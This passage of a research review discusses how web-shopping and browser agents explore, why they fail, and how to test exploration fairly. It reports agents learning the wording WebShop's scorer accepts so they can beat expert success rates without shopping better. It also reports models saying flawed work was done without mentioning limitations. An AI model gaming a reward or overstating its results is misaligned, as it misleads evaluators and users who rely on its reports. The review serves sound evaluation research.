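A small trained model that beats the experts' success rate may not shop better than they do. Agents trained on WebShop's reward can learn which wording the scoring program accepts, and the program scored the experts' purchases lower than human judges did. An agent could therefore beat the experts' success rate by learning that wording, while exploring less than they did.

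### Do current models still make the same mistakes?

Higher benchmark scores can show better exploration. Gan and colleagues looked for the first serious error in each of GPT-5.5's 102 failures under their best condition. In 32 of them, the agent scrolled up and down without finding anything new or changing its approach. It repeated the same action in seven, repeated searches in three and moved in circles between pages in two, so loops of some kind caused 43% of the failures. The agent answered too early in another 13 and ran out of steps before reaching the right page in 13 more.

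More steps might not have helped. By the agent's own estimates, its first action completed 23.6% of the task on average and its second another 19.0%, but its sixth added only 4.2%. Human reviewers examined 40 failures in which the agent had used all 25 steps, and the highest progress it reached in each averaged 56% of the task.

The guide's effect suggests that the agent often had trouble finding its way. The agent solved 20 tasks only with the guide, and its average number of actions on those tasks fell from 15.0 to 8.9. But with the guide it also failed 14 tasks that it had solved without it, sometimes because an incomplete instruction led it to the wrong page. The net gain of six tasks could be due to chance.

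These failures probably reflect the set-up as much as the model. GPT-5.5 completed 38.2% of the tasks after human correction, while the older GPT-5 completed 68.7% of the same set in WebChallenger. The most common failure, aimless scrolling, was also one that Yang and colleagues had removed two years earlier by giving their agent whole pages. Each condition was run only once per task, so the exact shares could change in a repeat.

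Newer models make very few navigation errors when they know where to work. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. They saw only screenshots and could take at least 100 turns. Terra and Opus lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

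Most of the remaining errors were reading errors. Misread values caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning a limitation. An agent with this fault could misread the size on a product page and buy the wrong item without expressing doubt.

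However, office tasks require little exploration, because the agent receives the files and a description of what to change. WebShop is a better test of whether capable models search well, and in *HarnessX*, agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got stuck in loops on it. The same two models found the right item about 90% of the time on the websites built by Chung and colleagues, so strong models can evidently explore well under some conditions.

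### How to test exploration fairly

A fair test would start with two agents that differ only in how they explore. They would use the same version of the same model, receive the same page text and have the same actions available. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) follows this principle when testing whether predictions about the next page help GPT-4o choose an action. It runs all three versions in the same harness because the software around the model can change the results.

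If the method involves training, both agents should also start from the same model and train with the same reward, number of rollouts and number of training steps. Comparing a new agent with a score copied from another paper isn't enough, as the uncertainty over the duplicate-observation penalty showed. Several training runs are needed to tell whether the gain is larger than the usual variation between runs.

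The budget should cover every token the system uses, including those used to judge pages, write reflections and choose where to go back to. Actions on the website should have a separate limit, since a real site may be slow or restrict visitors. The baseline should use the same total budget for repeated attempts, with a model choosing among the results, as in the test that reduced tree search's apparent advantage.

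For WebShop, both agents need the full catalogue and the same number of results per page. The experimenter can search with the text of each request, then use the hidden reward to find where the first full match appears. This divides the tasks into those with a match on the first page, those with a match only on pages two to five, and those that require a different query. In the choice-oracle experiment, searching with the request text did not return a full match in 14.6% of tasks. At that rate, nearly 1,800 of WebShop's 12,087 requests would require a different query.

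The following invented results show why the division matters. Each group has the same number of tasks.

| Where the first full match appears | Baseline | Agent that reads better | Agent that explores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| Pages two to five | 20% | 26% | 36% |
| Only with a different query | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| All tasks | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Both new agents gain ten points overall. The agent that reads better gains most on tasks where the match was already on the first page, while almost all of the better explorer's gain comes from the other tasks. The groups don't separate the two skills perfectly, because an agent that reads well is also better at noticing that the first page has nothing suitable. The test would need roughly 300 tasks per agent in a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% within that group.

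The experimenter should publish both these success rates and what the agents did. The most useful figures would be how often each agent turned a page or changed its query, which items it opened, and the best reward available among those items. If an agent succeeds more often on later-page tasks without opening better items, exploration can't be the reason for the improvement.

A further condition would use the weaker oracle that the WebShop paper did not include. This oracle opens all 50 results and leaves the baseline agent to judge them. If the baseline's success rate rises to that of the exploring agent, the baseline was already able to recognise the right product and mainly needed help finding it. If its success rate hardly changes, a better search strategy is unlikely to help much, although the long list could make the right product harder to spot.

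A test on WebArena would need tasks with similar properties, such as finding an order that isn't on the first page of the order history. It should use the corrected evaluator and count any omitted tasks separately. It should also average results by template, because the 812 tasks come from only 241 templates and several versions of one easy request shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Evaluators need to handle technical failures the same way for both agents. Yang and colleagues restarted episodes when WebArena's forum limited posting or a login expired. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that timeouts and pages that fail to load can change results regardless of what the agent decides. If only one agent is allowed to restart after such a failure, it gets an extra attempt.
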